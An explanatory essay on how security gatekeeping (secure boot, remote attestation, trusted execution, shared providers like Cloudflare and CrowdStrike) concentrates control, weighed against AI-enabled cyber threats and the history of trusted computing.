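# Security measures that concentrate control, and how to weigh them against centralized power under AI

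## What makes a security measure shift control?

Many computer security measures allow only what someone has approved. Some phones install only apps that carry the phone maker's signature, and some company laptops start only an operating system that the company recognises. An AI developer may offer its strongest model only to customers it has vetted. Some policy proposals would go further and have AI chips block work that breaks a built-in rule. Each of these measures needs a gatekeeper, a party whose approval a program, device, user or model needs before the system accepts it.

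Gatekeeping can improve security a good deal, because an attacker's program rarely has approval. It can also change who decides what software runs. Owners who approve software for their own machines keep those decisions, but if one firm approves software for a billion phones, the decisions move to that firm. Control becomes more concentrated, in this sense, when a few firms or states make a larger share of the decisions about what others may run, read or build.

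The trade-off between security and control has become more pressing with AI-enabled attackers, meaning people, groups or states that use AI models to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. But the dispute is much older. In *Trusted Computing*, written in 2003 for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, Schoen argued that new security hardware for personal computers would protect users but also let outsiders enforce rules on a computer against its owner's wishes.

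### Signing keys and the start-up chain

Approval on a computer usually takes the form of a digital signature. The approver generates two linked numbers, keeps one secret (the signing key) and publishes the other (the public key). To approve a program, the approver runs it through a hash function, which reduces any file to a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one letter of the file changes. The approver then combines the fingerprint with the signing key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature was made for that file with the approver's key, but only someone with the signing key can make a new signature, so whoever holds that key has the power to approve programs. A thief who copies it can make a malicious program pass the check.

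Signatures matter most while a machine is starting, because software that loads early controls everything that loads after it. Gloria Z (2026) describes the sequence in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. A small program in the processor's permanent memory runs first and loads the firmware. The firmware prepares the memory and attached devices, then loads a bootloader. The bootloader finds the kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages the hardware for every application. Under secure boot, the firmware runs the bootloader only if it has a valid signature, and designers can extend the same check to other stages. A virus that has replaced the bootloader then fails to start, because its author could not sign it.

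The chain starts with the program in permanent memory and the public key used for the first signature check. No earlier stage checks either one. Every other check relies on this starting point, which is called the root of trust. Whoever chooses it ultimately decides what the machine will start.

Measured boot is a related technique that blocks nothing and only keeps a record. As each stage loads, the chip computes the stage's fingerprint and folds it into a protected register R by the rule

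R(new) = H(R(old), H(stage)),

where H is the hash function. Nobody has a practical way to run H backwards, so software that loads late cannot steer the register to a value of its choosing and erase the trace of what loaded before it. At the end of start-up, one short number stands for the whole sequence of software.

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner or operator. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual method, in which the processor encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. The processor keeps the decryption keys in registers that no software can read. A cloud company's administrators, who could ordinarily read a customer's memory, then see only encrypted data, although they can still see which parts of memory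 the program uses and when.

The protection stops at the edge of the chip. In Gloria Z's example, a user runs an AI assistant in a protected part of Amazon's cloud and confirms that exactly the right program is running there. If the assistant sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude model, Anthropic receives them, because its servers are outside the protected part. The customer also still has to trust somebody, relying less on the cloud operator and more on the chip's maker. RAND's list of available hardware includes only a handful of makers, chiefly AMD, Intel, IBM and Arm.

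### Remote attestation, step by step

Secure boot controls which software a machine will run, while remote attestation uses a signed statement from a chip to show a distant party which software the machine is running. Suppose a bank wants to deal only with laptops whose software nobody has tampered with. At the factory, the chip's maker fuses a unique secret key into each chip and issues a certificate that the chip is genuine, signed with the maker's own root key. When a customer later connects, the exchange works as follows.

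1. The bank's server sends the laptop a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip joins this number to the fingerprint in its register and signs the pair with an attestation key, which the fused key certifies.
3. The laptop returns the signed statement together with the certificate.
4. The server follows the certificate back to the maker's root key and checks the signature. It also confirms that the random number is the one it just sent, so that an infected laptop cannot replay a statement it recorded while it was still clean.
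5. The server looks up the fingerprint on its own list of accepted fingerprints, and lets the customer in or turns the customer away.

Everything before the last step is arithmetic with one right answer, but the bank chooses what goes on the list. As Schoen points out, the fingerprint only distinguishes one program from another, and doesn't show whether software is good or bad, safe or compromised. A customer's computer produces an unfamiliar fingerprint if it has a virus, but also if it runs a more secure operating system than the bank had in mind. The server treats both cases the same way unless somebody at the bank has added the more secure system to the list.

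The list is one of three sources of power. Another is the certificate, because a laptop whose maker the bank does not recognise fails the check however clean its software is. The established chip makers therefore have some say over who can take part at all. The third is the power to demand attestation. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes many of the standards, states that the party that checks must have privileges to grant or withhold, since a check that only feeds an unread log does nothing for security. How much power the demand carries depends on how badly people need what lies behind it. A hobby forum that insisted on attestation would mostly lose visitors, whereas a bank or a tax office could make its list binding on nearly everyone.

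The same exchange can also constrain the stronger party. Gloria Z reports that Apple, WhatsApp, Google and a smaller company, Tinfoil, have designed private AI services in which the user's device requires attestation from the company's server. The device sends nothing until it has confirmed that the server runs software the company cannot look into. Cloud customers use attestation in much the same way to check on their providers. Whether attestation centralizes control therefore depends on who demands the check and who has to pass it.

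### Four questions for any measure

The points at which attestation gives someone power have counterparts in other security measures, including ones that involve no special hardware. Four questions help identify them: who holds the key, who can change the rule, whether the person bound by it can refuse or leave, and whether outsiders can check what the gatekeeper does.

Who holds the key comes first because it can determine whether an otherwise identical measure also restricts the owner. Suppose a laptop starts only signed operating systems. In one version, the owner generates the signing key and keeps it in a drawer. A thief cannot start the machine with other software and a virus cannot replace the system, but the owner can switch to a different system by signing it. In the other version, the vendor keeps the key. The chip, the mathematics and the protection against the thief are the same,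 but now the owner cannot switch systems without the vendor's signature either. Schoen criticized the designs of 2003 for failing to separate software that protects an owner from software that protects a computer against its owner. Owners do lose keys and fall for requests to sign things they should not, and a vendor with a professional security staff may well guard a key better. That is a real argument for giving the vendor the key, but it has to be weighed against what the vendor can then do with it.

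A rule that is harmless at the time of purchase may become harmful later. Schoen borrows an example from the security specialist Lucky Green, in which a program regularly fetches a list of banned documents from some authority and refuses to display them. If attestation were used to detect altered copies of the program, owners would find the ban nearly impossible to override, and the authority could withdraw a document from computers around the world by adding a line to the list. The authority's power comes from its right to update the list, without any transfer of keys, and most modern software gives its vendor a right to update.

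Whether people can refuse a measure is harder to judge, because a formally voluntary measure can be compulsory in practice. Developers of attestation hardware said that any owner could decline to attest or switch the chip off. Schoen replied that owners would face enormous pressure to attest once the services they needed required it. The Microsoft Network had once briefly refused to serve pages to rival browsers, and users got around this by setting their browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. A signed statement from a chip prevents that workaround. Schoen proposed an owner override, which would let a computer's owner choose the contents of its attestation but would rule out uses such as catching cheats in online games.

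Whether outsiders can check a system depends on both its software and its hardware. For software, a workable solution is a transparency log, a public record of every released version that nobody can secretly edit. The Trusted Computing Group concedes that such a log does not guarantee that anyone has inspected the software, but it does stop an operator from installing a malicious version and hiding it. Without a log or an audit, the software's fingerprint is of little use to a customer. If a state compelled a cloud provider to install a compromised version, the attestation would contain that version's correct fingerprint, but the customer would have no way to interpret it. Hardware is harder to check. Schoen warned that owners cannot tell whether a security chip follows its published design, and that a dishonest chip could leak secrets inside its attestations. Twenty-three years later, Gloria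 Z still ranks the difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest problem with trusted execution environments.

Which of these questions matters most depends on whom the measure protects. If it protects the people it binds, their freedom to leave probably matters most, because a gatekeeper who can lose users has a reason to behave well in the other respects. But that freedom defeats the purpose of a measure meant to protect third parties. A rule built into AI chips would not stop attackers if any buyer could decline it. For these measures, limits on changing the rule and outside inspection matter most, and a proposal that is weak on both requires a great deal of trust.

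### The threat as of December 2026

How much control people should be willing to hand over depends on the threat. The strongest evidence about AI capability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted way in.

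*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the imaginary company kept its corporate, management and research systems in three separate domains, encrypted or signed its internal traffic, ran protective software on its machines and reserved a workstation for administrators. The models started with a network connection but no login to any domain, and had to recover the stored, scrambled password of the research domain's main administrator account. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first success on an easier, weakly defended network,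 which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human or AI defenders were watching for intruders, and a Windows feature that shields stored credentials was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models fake connections from inside the network and skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first. AISI noted, though, that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. The $168 is the cost of breaking into a small, unwatched network, and few organisations worth attacking run one quite like it. Still, many organisations have old systems and careless users that Zero Energy lacked.

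Counts of software flaws point the same way. By the security firm VulnCheck's count, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities passed 100,000 entries for 2026 on November 13. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) also gives a second tracker's figures, which were 97,664 a day later and 48,150 for all of 2025, and cites a VulnCheck researcher who attributes most of the new entries to searching with AI. But the share of flaws that attackers exploit has held at about 1.4% this year, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of recorded flaws grew by 45%. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to discover, or 1.3%, which is about the same as the share for all flaws.

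If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays steady while the total grows, the number exploited still rises, and 1.4% of 100,000 flaws would be 1,400. Attackers are also getting quicker. Garrity's median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers, who use a narrower count, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers suspect that attackers use AI to study new patches and work out how to attack machines that have not yet installed them. Exploitation tends to trail disclosure by months or years, so Garrity considers it too early to say whether exploitation will catch up.

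British officials revised their assessment within a month. On November 3 the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. But Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise with the number of flaws. Three weeks later the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, none of the weaknesses was new, and the victims were often organisations that had neglected basic security.

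The test results are a strong reason to improve security soon, but so far the attacks in the field succeed mostly through holes that prompt patching and ordinary care would close. Those attacks are not evidence that the world needs a new layer of approval. Even patching involves a kind of gatekeeper, since machines rely on the vendor's signature to accept an update, but vendors already have that power.

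### Why concentrated control counts as a danger

Whoever controls access can abuse that control. In Schoen's commercial examples, a website requires a particular browser so that visitors can't avoid its ads, and a publisher's file server rejects a competitor's software. Neither restriction has anything to do with security, though a company could present either as a security measure. Governments have greater temptations to abuse such control. Gloria Z wants AI rules to be enforceable, but warns that strict enforcement of access controls and content monitoring could turn into mass surveillance, and counts that among the worst ways AI governance could fail.

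An attacker can compromise even an honest gatekeeper. A signing key that a billion devices accept is a single point of failure, a part whose failure or capture brings down everything that depends on it. The Trusted Computing Group observes that one bad software release can make an entire fleet of machines unsafe at once, however trustworthy the hardware. AI-enabled attackers make this problem worse, because the measures meant to keep them out also create the targets most worth attacking. The power to approve software for everybody is worth far more to an attacker than one company's files, taken in a break-in that costs a few hundred dollars.

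The remaining danger is political. Rulers have usually needed the cooperation of many people, including officials, engineers, publishers and soldiers, and the chance that some will refuse limits what they can attempt. If a few keys determine which computers start, which programs run and which messages people can open, a ruler needs far fewer people to cooperate. Nobody can count this risk the way VulnCheck counts flaws, and a security team choosing between two products has little reason to consider it, since the harm would fall on the whole society, perhaps many years later.

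## When is defence cheaper or better under one provider?

Much of the concentration in computer security happened without anyone ordering it. Over the past twenty years, many organisations have each decided that a large firm could filter their email or protect their website better or more cheaply than they could. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how separate efforts combine to provide protection.

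### Three ways for efforts to combine

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, imagines several parties who all depend on one system. Party i puts in effort x(i), at a cost of c(i) per unit, and gains v(i) if the system works. The chance that it works, P(F), rises with the level of protection F, although each extra unit of protection adds less than the one before. Party i can therefore expect to gain

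P(F) · v(i) − c(i) · x(i).

Varian compares three formulas for F:

- Total effort: F = x(1) + x(2) + … + x(n)
- Best shot: F = max(x(1), x(2), …, x(n))
- Weakest link: F = min(x(1), x(2), …, x(n))

When protection depends on total effort, each party is willing to add effort until another unit would cost it more than it gains. The party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, v/c, wants the most protection. Once it has provided that much, the others already have more than they would have provided themselves, so they do nothing. Suppose the system works with probability P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), where F is total effort. A working system is worth 10 to a large firm and 4 to a small one, and each unit of effort costs the firm providing it 1. The large firm adds effort until the chance of failure falls to 1 in 10. The small firm would have stopped at 1 in 4, so it contributes nothing. This is still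 too little protection, because the large firm ignores the small firm's gain. Counting both gains, the best failure rate would be 1 in 14.

Reports of attacks combine roughly in this way, since each user who marks a message as spam gives a filter a little more evidence. An authority can help by assigning the work to the party that can do it most cheaply, which may not be the one with the most to gain. Varian shows that a fine equal to everyone else's losses would give the lowest-cost party the right incentive.

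Under best shot, one party again does all the work, and Varian takes it to be the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost. Patches and detection rules fit this case fairly well, because everyone can copy the best one and a second, weaker version adds nothing. But because only the best effort counts, a party that wants better protection may settle for what another has already built. If the small firm in the example has already built its defence, the large firm expects to gain 7.5 by relying on it and only 6.7 by building a better one. A central body that paid once for the better version could leave both firms better off. The economic case for a single provider is strongest here, because duplicated work is wasted.

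A company network that an intruder can enter with one stolen password is closer to the weakest-link case. Nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful party, so everyone drops to that level. Both firms in the example stop at a failure rate of 1 in 4, when 1 in 7 would be best for them jointly. If costs differ between parties, adding more parties makes matters worse, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom care is very expensive. Varian's remedy is a legal standard of care, under which a party that falls short must pay for the others' losses. Somebody has to set that standard and check that it is met, but they don't have to run everyone's computers. A weakest-link problem is therefore a reason for common rules, which require much less power than common ownership of the defence.

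### How spam moved email to a few firms

Spam filtering is partly a total-effort problem, because reports from many users add up, and partly a best-shot problem, because a provider can apply its best filter to every customer. A firm that handles mail for a million domains (internet names such as example.org) can recognise a new spam campaign from its first copies and block the rest, while a company with its own server may see only one copy.

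Spam also costs far more to fight than it earns. *Security Economics* (Anderson, 2012) gives the example of Rustock, a network of hijacked computers (a botnet) that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010. Its operators made about $3.5 million, while fighting spam cost the world about $1 billion. In proportion to its share of spam, Rustock cost other people roughly $100 for each dollar it earned. Domain owners used to routinely run their own mail servers. As *Who reads your email?* (APNIC, 2023) explains, running a mail server well while blocking spam became hard enough that most now pay someone else to do it.

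Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021), in *Who's Got Your Mail?*, followed 93,538 popular domains from 2017 to 2021. The share that ran their own mail server fell from 11.7% to 7.9%, while Google's share rose from 26.2% to 28.5% and Microsoft's from 7.9% to 10.8%. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, examined the million most popular domains and found that the share running their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% on July 18, 2026. On that date, Google received mail for 21.8% of the domains that accept mail, and Microsoft for 16.8%.

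The two sets of figures for self-run servers seem to disagree mostly because they use different methods. Berezin relies on the server name in a domain's public records, and Liu and colleagues show that such names can mislead. One company listed a mail server under its own name, but the machine that answered belonged to Google. Berezin's 22.4% is therefore probably too high, though both series move in the same direction. Smaller sites appear to rely less on Google and Microsoft. DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026) covers 30 million domains and places about three-quarters of email hosting outside those two companies, much of it with regional companies that probably bundle email with a website. All these figures count domains, which may each have one mailbox or a hundred thousand.

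Large providers also gain power over people who are not their customers. Berezin notes that anyone who sets up a new mail server in 2026 will struggle to get its messages accepted at scale. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to publish a DMARC record, which specifies what receiving servers should do with a message that fails a check of its sender's identity. Publication jumped, and 458,467 of the domains in Berezin's data now have such a record. The two firms changed the behaviour of much of the internet without a law or a vote, but this added rather little security because they required only that a record exist, and most of the records specify no action against failing messages.

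Because a few gangs cause much of the damage from spam, Anderson recommends that governments spend more on arresting them. Britain set aside an extra £650 million for cyber-security from 2011 to 2015, but only £20 million went to the police. Arrests protect everyone, including people who run their own servers, without adding a gatekeeper to email.

### Floods of traffic and AI crawlers

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website with traffic from many hijacked devices until real visitors cannot get through. Firms such as Cloudflare route all of the site's traffic through their own machines, discard the flood and pass on the rest. More than 80% of the potential victims interviewed for *Fine-Grained Endpoint-Driven In-Network Traffic Control for Proactive DDoS Attack Mitigation* (2017) bought protection from such a provider. But visitors' connections then end at the provider,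 which some government bodies and medical foundations consider a serious loss of privacy.

Size helps a great deal against the largest denial-of-service attacks. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* describes a record attack of 31.4 terabits per second. No newspaper or hospital could afford to keep that much capacity idle, but a provider's customers can share it because attackers seldom hit them all at once. Cloudflare (2026) puts its capacity at 500 terabits per second and says it blocked 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2026. Because 96% of them ended within ten minutes, automatic detection matters more than a skilled analyst on call. These figures come from a company that sells protection, although it offers the basic service for free.

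The same figures show that most sites do not need the largest provider. About 98% of the attacks stayed below one gigabit per second, which can take down a single server but is well within the capacity of many hosting companies. Only 251 exceeded one terabit per second, down from 805 in the previous quarter, and Cloudflare suggests that police action against four large botnets earlier in the year may explain the fall. The company also sends a free list of attacking addresses to more than 800 other networks, so some of what it learns from its size reaches people whose traffic it never handles.

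Cloudflare's share of all websites rose from 3.9% in January 2016 to 19.4% in January 2022, then stayed near that level until August 2025, when it was 19.7%, according to W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of reverse proxy services* (2025). By July 16, 2026 it had reached 23.9%, and W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026) gives the company 83.9% of the sites that use a known reverse proxy service. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) looked up the internet addresses of the top million sites in February 2026 and found that 40% of those they could match to an owner belonged to Cloudflare, though sites with several addresses were counted several times. Among the thousand most popular sites, Cloudflare's share of addresses was 14.5%. The researchers think lower-ranked sites choose Cloudflare for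 its free and cheap plans, which include bot detection by default.

The recent growth coincides with a surge in AI crawlers, programs that copy web pages to train AI models. Training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026). *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) describes museum and library servers that strained or broke as crawlers tried to copy entire collections. Of the 43 institutions in that survey, 39 reported a recent rise in traffic, according to NISO's *Of AI Training Bots and Cultural Heritage* (2025). Many research repositories have turned to services like Cloudflare, and the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory warns that such defences also block human readers and useful programs. AI crawlers have therefore very likely pushed more sites towards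 large providers, though it is impossible to tell from the market shares alone how much of the growth they caused.

The provider then makes decisions that each site used to make. TechRadar's *‘The only losers from this will be Cloudflare’s customers. Mainly, publishers’* (2026) reported that from September 2026 Cloudflare would block AI agents and training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements, for all newly added domains. Site owners can change this setting, but many never change defaults, and a new search engine or AI company now has to take one firm's settings into account.

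It is unclear how well the blocking stops determined scrapers. Gundelach and colleagues loaded 10,000 popular sites with four versions of automated browsers, and 37% of the Cloudflare sites blocked at least one version. Some sites had blocked only a version of Chromium that runs without a visible window and is labelled that way in its requests. When the researchers removed the label and tried those sites again, 75% of the ones that responded let the browser in. Such a check mostly catches programs that are accurately labelled, which is one reason some firms want to use attestation to verify what a device is instead.

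### When a shared defence fails

When a provider fails, the customers who share it are affected together. In November 2025 a fault inside Cloudflare interrupted its content delivery, bot checks and email security at the same time. According to IDM's *DDoS attack surge threatens critical infrastructure*, engineers first suspected a botnet attack before they traced the problem to their own systems.

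*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) makes the general case against a software monoculture, in which nearly everyone runs the same program. Its target is Microsoft Windows, which by one estimate made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. The Slammer and Nimda worms had spread rapidly because the next machine they reached was likely to run the same software. The report distinguishes redundancy, which means having spare machines, from diversity, which means having different kinds of machine. Spares protect against random faults, but an attack that works on the original also works on an identical spare. The report proposes that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry. It also calls for Microsoft to publish the specifications that rivals need to make compatible products, since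 customers can diversify only if they are able to switch. The report's publisher, an industry association, had opposed Microsoft during the company's antitrust case, though that does not affect the logic of the argument.

On July 19, 2024, a security product caused widespread computer failures without any attacker. The US firm CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of intrusion. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine, and it regularly downloads new detection data. CrowdStrike sent out a data file that made Falcon read beyond the end of a list in memory. Windows crashed, and crashed again at every restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the affected machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

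Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had failed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. CrowdStrike would have been far below a 50% limit on any one product's share. The damage was so large because CrowdStrike's customers included many organisations that other people depend on, so a product's share of machines can badly understate how much would stop if it failed. Backup machines that ran Falcon could crash too, because they added redundancy but not diversity.

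Central detection is valuable because CrowdStrike can protect every customer within minutes of noticing a new attack on one of them, but the faulty file that caused the outage spread by the same route. Afterwards the company began to release these updates in stages, so that a fault would appear on a few machines first, and gave customers more control over when they receive them. Staged release is an inexpensive safeguard that doesn't require replacing the provider. It works less well against an intruder who takes over the update system, because malicious code can stay inactive until it has reached every customer.

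### A hundred hospitals

To compare the gains and risks of a shared system, suppose that 100 hospitals run separate computer systems, and that attackers have an independent 1% chance of compromising each one in any year. The hospitals could instead share one system with a yearly risk of either 1% or 0.1%, but compromising it would affect them all.

| Arrangement | Average number of hospitals compromised per year | Chance of at least one compromise in a year | Chance that all 100 fall in the same year |
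|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate systems, 1% risk each | 1 | 63% | 1 in 10^200 |
| One shared system, 1% risk | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| One shared system, 0.1% risk | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If hospitals share a system that is no safer than their old ones, the average loss stays the same, but losing every hospital at once goes from practically impossible to something to expect about once a century. The better shared system cuts the average loss by nine-tenths, but still has about a 3% chance of taking down every hospital within 30 years. With separate systems, the chance of losing even ten hospitals in the same year would be roughly 1 in 13 million.

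The choice between the separate systems and the better shared one depends on how much worse it is to lose all the hospitals at once. If one hospital fails, ambulances can go to another, but not if they all fail. Suppose that losing all 100 together does k times as much harm as losing 100 at different times. The separate systems then cause one hospital's worth of harm a year on average, and the shared one causes 0.1 × k hospitals' worth, so sharing is better only if k is below 10. More generally, a shared system is worth having only if it reduces the risk of failure by a factor greater than k.

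A hospital that decides for itself has little reason to make this calculation. It joins because the shared system cuts its own yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%, and its decision barely changes the chance that every hospital in the region loses service at once. An insurer does have a reason. If it covers 100 hospitals with separate systems, it can plan for about one claim a year, but if they share a system, it must be able to pay 100 claims at once. Anderson recalls a 2005 debate about why so few firms sold insurance against computer attacks. One suggestion was that monoculture made losses too closely linked for the business to be profitable, though Rainer Böhme, who raised the question, had no clear answer.

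The comparison makes generous assumptions about both sides. Hospitals with separate systems often buy the same operating system and the same security product. If one common component has a 0.1% chance each year of failing everywhere, these hospitals run the same risk of total failure as they would under the better shared system, in addition to their ordinary losses.

A shared system is also a richer target, so its 0.1% may not last. Varian adds to the model an attacker who gains w if the system fails and pays d for each unit of attack. The attacker gives up if the defender's cost-to-benefit ratio, c/v, is lower than the attacker's, d/w. Otherwise the defender has to use every resource available. Merging 100 hospitals multiplies v by 100, but if it also multiplies w by 100, the comparison doesn't change. The value of what a large provider guards then gives it no advantage, and it can drive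 attackers away only if it defends at a lower cost per unit of effort.

### The price of diversity

Defenders of a common system reply that diversity is expensive. Two systems need two sets of specialists, two streams of patches and twice the testing, and a small security team may end up guarding both badly. Suppose the hospitals split into two groups on different systems, and dividing the team's effort raises each system's yearly risk of failure from 0.1% to 0.5%. The average loss rises fivefold, to half a hospital a year. But the chance of losing every hospital in the same year falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 40,000, if the two systems fail independently. A health ministry might well accept that trade-off, but a hospital director judged on this year's incidents probably would not.

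Using different systems can also give attackers more targets when those systems share a network. If one hospital runs two systems on the same network, an intruder can enter through either, so two systems with a 1% risk each give a combined risk of almost 2%. If two hospitals run different systems on separate networks, a flaw in one system does not affect the other hospital. Standardising within an organisation can therefore be sensible even where standardising across a whole country is not.

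Geer and colleagues themselves accepted central defence in some cases. Diversity cannot protect a unique target, such as an air traffic control system, but society can concentrate skilled people around it. Geer and colleagues thought advanced countries had mostly done this for their core systems, and that the danger lay with the millions of ordinary machines owned by non-experts. Cloud providers have since moved many ordinary users' data into a few expertly guarded places. This probably reduces the everyday losses that worried Geer's group in 2003, but it increases the number of systems whose failure a society cannot tolerate.

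AI-enabled attackers weaken one argument for diversity, which is that different systems need different attacks. A worm in 2003 could not infect a machine it was not written for, and its author needed time and skill to write another. In AISI's test, the best model broke into a hardened network for a median of $168, so attacking 100 different networks of that kind one by one would cost about $17,000. Real hospitals have defenders, unlike the test network, but the expense of writing a separate attack for each system no longer offers much protection by itself. Diversity still helps against accidents like CrowdStrike's, and it gives defenders time to learn from the first attack before the attacker reaches every system.

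### A defender's advantage with one weak point

Jason Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, expects AI to favour defenders in the end. In a talk on June 24, 2026, he predicted that within two to five years software would ship without security bugs, leaving attackers nothing to exploit, because every developer would check new code with a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos before releasing it. Power stations and other industrial systems would take longer. The underlying reason, he argues in *The Permanent Defender Advantage has a Single Point of Failure*, is that software can only be wrong in a limited number of ways that are useful to an attacker.

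The single point of failure is the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and let anyone with a copy run it. Clinton warned that a leak would reverse defenders' advantage overnight. But if defenders could not rely on access to the model, they would switch to open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Anthropic therefore has to guard the weights while giving as many defenders as possible access to the model, and Clinton proposes to do both with trusted execution environments. In Varian's terms this is a best-shot defence, in which one excellent model protects everybody, except that a thief could use the same model to attack them.

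The argument for keeping the weights secret is persuasive for the next few years, while much old software remains unrepaired and a stolen model could find flaws faster than owners could patch them. It is less clear that defenders would need secrecy to keep a permanent advantage. If developers had already used the model to remove every flaw it could find, a thief who ran it on the same software would find little. The weights would mainly endanger software that nobody had fixed or updated.

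Clinton's timetable also suggests that the secret will not last. Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026) reports an estimate that open-weight models trail the leading ones by seven to ten months in advanced cyber capabilities. Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026) describes this estimate as Clinton's personal view. On that schedule, comparable open-weight models would appear between January and April 2027, well before software becomes free of bugs. Attackers would then have the capability without stealing it, and defenders would no longer depend on a few companies for it.

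## What did trusted computing do to the personal computer?

The companies behind the personal computer planned trusted computing, whereas nobody planned email's move to a few large firms. The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), whose founders included Microsoft, Intel, IBM and HP, published a design in 2000 for a security chip that would record which software a PC had started. In June 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, a version of Windows due in 2004 that would build on this work. The alliance soon became the Trusted Computing Group, and Microsoft renamed Palladium the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB).

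Critics of trusted computing predicted that owners would lose control of their PCs. Most PCs now have a trusted computing chip and check signatures as they start, but their owners can still install almost anything. The critics' predictions were unusually detailed, so it is possible to check which were right.

### What the designs offered

Schoen's 2003 report for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) divides the plans into four features, including remote attestation. Memory curtaining would stop other programs, and even the operating system, from reading a program's protected memory. Secure input and output would give a program a private path to the keyboard and screen, so that spyware could not record what the user typed. Sealed storage would tie an encryption key to one program on one machine.

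Schoen illustrates sealed storage with a private diary. In 2001 a worm called SirCam emailed copies of people's files to strangers. If such a worm sent out a sealed diary, the recipient couldn't read it, because only the original program on the original computer could obtain the key. If a virus altered that program, the program could no longer open the diary either. This would limit what an intruder could do with a software flaw, though it wouldn't remove the flaw.

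The same features could let a studio control how people used a film they had bought. The studio's server could require attestation and send the film only to a player that enforced the studio's rules. Sealed storage would stop any other player from opening the file, and curtaining would stop other programs from copying the film out of memory. Businesses could put similar limits on documents, for example by making every internal email unreadable after 90 days. Bill Gates said that Microsoft had started with music but then realised that "e-mail and documents were far more interesting domains".

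### Control over compatibility

The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson thought the greatest danger was to competition. In his 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, he warned that whoever controlled which programs could work together would be able to create new monopolies, and that open systems such as Linux might not survive.

*Cryptography and Competition Policy*, which Anderson published the next year, gives the fuller argument, starting from a rule about the value of software companies. A company's existing customers are worth about as much to it as they would have to spend to switch to a rival. If they were worth more, a rival could profitably pay them to move, and if they were worth less, the company could raise its prices. Suppose leaving Microsoft Office would cost a law firm $40,000 in training, installation and file conversion. Microsoft can then charge the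 firm up to about $40,000 more than a rival would before the firm gains by leaving. If the cost of leaving doubled, the firm would be worth twice as much to Microsoft.

Trusted computing could raise the cost of switching software much further. A client might send the law firm a document that only three named partners could open, and only in Microsoft's software. The firm needs to keep the document for six years in case somebody sues it for malpractice. To move to Linux, the firm would need permission from that client and perhaps a thousand others, some of whom would have fallen out with it, so it would probably have to keep its Windows machines.

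Rivals had usually overcome such barriers by studying a company's file format and writing a program that could read it. European law protected this practice, but Anderson (2003), in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, pointed out that the law gave people only a right to try. They would fail if a chip released the key only to approved programs. Linux faced another problem because its licence lets anyone change the code and share the result. A changed version has a new fingerprint, so it would lose access to protected files and services until somebody paid to have it certified.

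Microsoft replied that it would not certify anything centrally and that each application or content company would decide which systems to accept. Anderson thought this might make matters worse, because a Linux supplier would need approval from many companies in many countries and could not sue one central body. Most companies would support Windows first and might never support Linux.

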